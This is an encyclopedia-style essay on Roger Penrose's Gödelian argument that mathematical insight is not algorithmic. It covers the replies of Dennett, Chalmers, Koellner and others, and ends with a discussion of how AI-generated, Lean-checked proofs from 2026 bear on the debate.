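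In the second commentary, Davis complained of "slapdash scholarship". Feferman quoted the phrase and thought *Shadows of the Mind* contained "lots more" of it. For instance, Penrose had credited Rosser with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and Feferman with Turing's discovery about universal statements. But Feferman did not think such errors were enough to undermine Penrose's case. He was convinced that a computational model of the mind is extremely implausible, but the Gödelian argument did not strengthen this conviction.

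McCarthy had a different complaint. He wrote that Penrose answered objections without citing the people who had made them, so no critic could claim that Penrose had misunderstood him. This does not apply to Penrose's 1990 reply, in which he named his opponents at almost every point.

Gödel's own opinion was also at issue. Penrose wrote in 1990 that Gödel appreciated this type of argument in the 1930s and that nobody had properly refuted it since. He referred to a book by the mathematician Rudy Rucker. In 1993 Davis also quoted Gödel through Rucker, and a later correction in the journal noted that Rucker had taken the quotation from the philosopher Hao Wang.

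Pereira challenges Penrose with another statement by Gödel, citing a 1951 lecture. Gödel said that, as far as anyone had proved, a theorem-proving machine equivalent to mathematical insight might exist. People might even discover such a machine empirically, but they could not prove that it was equivalent to their insight, or even that all its theorems about finitary number theory were correct. Pereira adds that Gödel probably shared Penrose's belief that insight is not algorithmic, but never claimed that this followed from his theorem.

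After the second exchange, Penrose developed the argument at much greater length in *Shadows of the Mind*, and he was still defending it more than thirty years later. In the abstract of a talk for Oxford University's *Philosophy of Mathematics Seminar* (2025), he wrote that mathematical understanding cannot be based on any "known" family of axioms and rules, and that further arguments make it implausible to escape this conclusion by appealing to an unknown family.

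## Could mathematicians be following an algorithm they cannot know to be sound?

Penrose's argument does not rule out that mathematicians follow an algorithm they cannot know to be sound. In his 1990 reply, Penrose called this hypothetical algorithm X. It would set an absolute limit on human mathematics, since mathematicians could never learn that X is sound or that G(X) is true. Penrose thought X exceedingly unlikely, but said he had never called it mathematically impossible.

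### Why Penrose doubted that X exists

Penrose's main reason was still the one from his book, that mathematicians build their arguments from simple and obvious steps. If the algorithm X existed, they would only think they were relying on such steps, while really following something "horrendously complicated".

But people can find each step obvious without knowing a rule that covers every step they would ever find obvious, and G(X) depends on the whole rule. Gödel drew this distinction in his 1951 lecture, as Koellner (2018) explains in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*.

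Donald Perlis suggested that Pierre de Fermat might have reasoned according to ZFC in the seventeenth century, long before anyone formulated it, and discovered mathematical induction that way. Penrose objected that Fermat would then have been unable to understand ZFC's axioms, or at least to believe them. But the example requires only that Fermat was unable to know that the axioms are all true, and Boolos thought modern set theorists cannot even know that the axioms are consistent.

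Penrose also asked how X could have evolved. He found it implausible that an algorithm that helped our ancestors design mammoth traps would also be good at discerning obscure mathematical truths. Penrose (1996) added that the algorithm would have to handle questions far beyond ZF, since people can apply Gödel's procedure to ZF, and that such questions played no part in our ancestors' survival. He proposed that natural selection had favoured a general ability to understand, which he took to be non-computational. But a computational general ability to learn and reason could have evolved in the same way. The argument therefore counts much more against an algorithm specialised for advanced mathematics than against algorithms in general.

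Finally, Penrose pointed out that the mathematical community makes extraordinarily few mistakes. He thought an algorithm shaped by natural selection could not explain this, because most pure mathematics is so remote from experience.

### Dennett's fallible algorithms

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had suggested how a fallible algorithm could be this reliable in his commentary *Betting Your Life on an Algorithm* (1990). Chess is finite, so an algorithm could in principle find perfect play by examining every possible continuation, but this would take far too long. Practical chess programs examine only some continuations, so they can miss the best move. None is certain to checkmate every opponent, yet Dennett said one could safely bet one's life that the best of them would checkmate him.

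It is a fallacy to argue that because there is no practical algorithm for checkmate, no algorithm can explain a chess program's success. Dennett thought Penrose argued this way about mathematics. Even if there is no algorithm for recognising mathematical truth, the brain may run algorithms for something else, most plausibly for staying alive. As a by-product, those algorithms might recognise mathematical truths with high but imperfect reliability.

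Penrose's contradiction does not arise if X is fallible. If X sometimes classifies a false universal statement as true, then by Hilbert's observation the formal system that corresponds to X is inconsistent. Its Gödel sentence, G(X), is therefore false, so mathematicians who do not accept it are not overlooking a truth.

Turing had also thought that human mistakes resolve the difficulty. Penrose replied that it is hard to see how inaccuracy could make the brain work better. But mistakes matter to Dennett's argument because Penrose assumes that X is sound, not because they improve anyone's reasoning.

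In 1996 Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct their mistakes. One of his critics had mentioned Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map, which mathematicians accepted for eleven years before one of them found an error. Penrose noted that Kempe's work supplied an important ingredient of the successful 1976 proof. He was concerned with the ideal of what mathematicians can perceive in principle. He granted that it might seem "not unreasonable" for mathematicians to be computational even if this ideal is not, but asked how they could then come so close to it.

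Dennett had already questioned the ideal, asking whether Penrose was making an empirical claim if he meant that the mathematical community always corrects its mistakes in the end. Mathematicians cannot prove that it does, because they would be proving their own consistency.

### The second argument

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose restated his conclusion more carefully, saying that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound" algorithm to find out what is true. The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, accepted this but did not think it threatened artificial intelligence. If a sound formal system F captured human reasoning, F could not prove its own consistency, so we would expect people to be unable to establish it either.

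Penrose argued that people could inspect the axioms and rules of F and see that each is valid. Chalmers replied that F might be a program that simulates an entire brain, taking in a statement and eventually answering "yes" or "no". The rules of the corresponding formal system may be as complicated as the program, so people may have no way to see that they are valid.

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a second argument, which does not require anyone to inspect F. Chalmers thought it more interesting than the first and noted that most commentators had missed it. Let "I am F" mean that F captures all the methods of proof available to humans in principle. A mathematician then reasons as follows:

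1. Suppose I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. On my supposition the axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
4. Therefore G(F′) is true, and F′ does not prove it.
5. But I have just worked out that if I am F, then G(F′) is true. F′ has all my methods and also the axiom "I am F", so F′ should prove G(F′).
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

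Chalmers found the flaw in the second step, where the mathematician relies on being sound. He used an idea from Daryl McCullough, another commentator on the book, to show that being certain of one's own consistency leads to a contradiction even if one is not a formal system.

Suppose a mathematician knows elementary arithmetic, draws logical conclusions from her beliefs and knows what she believes. She can use Gödel's method to construct a sentence S equivalent to "I do not believe S". If she believed S, she would believe that she believes it, because she knows her own beliefs. She would also believe that she does not believe it, because that follows from S, so her beliefs would be inconsistent.

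She can follow this reasoning herself. If she is certain that her beliefs are consistent, she concludes that she does not believe S. But that conclusion is equivalent to S, so she now believes S, and her beliefs are inconsistent.

This argument is the proof of the second incompleteness theorem with "believes" in place of "proves". It holds whether or not her beliefs come from an algorithm. Chalmers concluded that Penrose had blamed the wrong assumption, and that people may be sound but cannot be unassailably certain of it.

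Penrose replied that mathematicians must trust their methods of proof, since a proof is meant to produce belief. To avoid the paradox, he limited the claim of soundness to statements that a particular computation never halts. He imagined a system that asserts such a statement exactly when it is true. No algorithm can do this, but the system can consistently believe that all its assertions are true. Chalmers's sentence is not about whether a computation halts, so the system never has to assert it.

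The example shows that a restricted belief in one's own soundness can be consistent, but the third step of the argument needs a stronger belief. The added axiom "I am F" says something about what humans can prove, not that a computation never halts. F could be right about every computation and still prove the false statement "I am not F", which would make F′ inconsistent. To be sure that F′ is sound, the mathematician must also trust what F proves about "I am F", which goes beyond Penrose's restriction.

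### How logicians have formalised the dispute

Koellner examined Penrose's two arguments by stating their assumptions as axioms. For the first, he used a theory of arithmetic, truth and what an idealised mathematician can prove. This mathematician knows every truth of logic, even those with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe, and can draw every conclusion that follows from what she knows. Koellner made the assumptions generous so that a negative result would be stronger.

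The theory proves Gödel's 1951 claim that either no machine matches the idealised mathematician's output, or there are mathematical questions she can never settle. Penrose needed the first alternative. But William Reinhardt proved that the theory is consistent with the existence of a Turing machine that matches her output exactly, and Timothy Carlson proved that she could even know that some machine does so. Reinhardt also proved that she cannot know of any particular machine that it matches her output.

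In Koellner's theory the idealised mathematician also knows that whatever she can prove is true. The theory avoids Chalmers's paradox by treating "she can prove that" as an operator, like "not", which prevents anyone from constructing a sentence about its own provability. So Penrose's first argument does not rule out that the mathematician is a machine, even if he is granted the self-trust that Chalmers denied him.

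The second argument needs a richer language, in which statements about truth and provability can apply to other such statements. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), Koellner constructed a consistent theory in such a language and proved that Penrose's argument is invalid in it. The theory can neither prove nor refute either of Gödel's alternatives, even with stronger principles about provability.

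Other logicians have reached similar conclusions. In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, Shapiro finds that the argument seems to use unrestricted notions of truth and knowability, which would make its premises inconsistent. In *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, Stern shows that no consistent theory can formalise it straightforwardly. He constructs a theory in which Penrose's general strategy yields a sound argument, but he considers that argument intuitively implausible.

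### Fallible programs that prove theorems

When Penrose and his critics argued about whether mathematical insight is algorithmic, no computer could do mathematical research at the level of leading mathematicians. Penrose doubted that one ever would. In 1996 he wrote that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could converse as fluently as the robot mathematician he had invented for a dialogue in *Shadows of the Mind*. He expected careful questioning would eventually expose a computer's lack of understanding. In 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *LLMs and self-referentiality* that AI models could discuss Gödel's theorem and many other subjects better than most people.

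Such programs also prove major theorems. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s. The conjecture compares how hard it is to compute two numbers from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both are sums of products of the table's entries, but some terms of the determinant have minus signs. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the determinant grows only polynomially with the size of the table, while the new proofs show that the number needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial. Aaronson noted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs end with a diagonal argument, the technique behind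 Turing's machine K and Gödel's sentence.

In 2018 Koellner needed a system whose consistency nobody could determine, and he chose PA with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as an extra axiom. This system is consistent exactly when the hypothesis is true. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis that he had obtained with Anthropic's models, in 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Mathematicians now know from this computer proof that Koellner's system is consistent.

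These programs are fallible. Aaronson (2026) says in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that researchers have had to retract several AI results that lacked a Lean certificate, but none that had one. A fallible program can thus produce reliable mathematics if another program checks its work. Penrose thought it inexplicable that a fallible algorithm should make so few lasting mistakes in abstract mathematics. Combining search with checking provides an explanation, and human mathematicians also check one another's proofs.

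The programs also support Dennett's suggestion that mathematical ability could be a by-product. Aaronson observes that nobody built in the models' ability to reason about Gödel's theorem, which came from the same training that enabled them to talk about Pokémon and plate tectonics. Penrose could object that they learned from human writing and so borrowed human insight. In 1996 he made a similar point about a computer that merely stores correct answers, since whoever compiles the answers must understand them. The objection is weaker against programs that prove conjectures no human had proved. But the programs' reliance on human writing limits what we can infer from them about evolution, because our ancestors had no library of mathematics to learn from.

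Penrose had tried to exclude trained programs in *Shadows of the Mind*. He argued that a robot that learned mathematics might be too complicated to understand, but people would know the procedure that produced it and could use this to construct a formal system for the robot's most careful assertions. But as Chalmers pointed out, people can know how to specify a system without knowing that it is sound. Developers of actual models are in this position. They have a complete copy of each model's instructions and numerical parameters, yet they cannot tell from these whether everything the model would confidently assert is true.

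The AI proofs do not refute Penrose's claim about what is possible in principle. A simple program that listed all the proofs in Lean's formal system would eventually reach every proof that Lean certifies, and Penrose never denied this. The models' achievement is finding such proofs in a reasonable time. Certified proofs therefore cannot show whether a machine can keep recognising sound new axioms beyond any fixed system. But nearly all published human mathematics also fits within ZFC, so it does not show that people can do this without an algorithm either.

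The proofs also don't reveal how people think, since a brain and a computer might reach the same theorem by different means. They are hard for people to learn from, too. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a version of the proof in ordinary mathematical language runs to 60,000 pages. In McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard says, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "raw research data" that still has to become scientific understanding.

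Penrose could reply that the programs have no understanding. But he had claimed that computation cannot reproduce even the outward results of understanding, such as what a mathematician writes. If programs can produce those results without understanding, that supports Searle's position, which Penrose rejected.

Penrose has continued to defend his view. In a 2024 conversation, which the Foundational Questions Institute posted in November 2026 as *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*, he explained why he believes consciousness goes beyond computable physics. That conversation and his 2025 abstract for the Oxford seminar both predate the proofs of autumn 2026. Aaronson considers Penrose's claim about Gödel and AI mistaken, and says most experts agree, but he allows that Penrose could still be right that consciousness depends on exotic physics.
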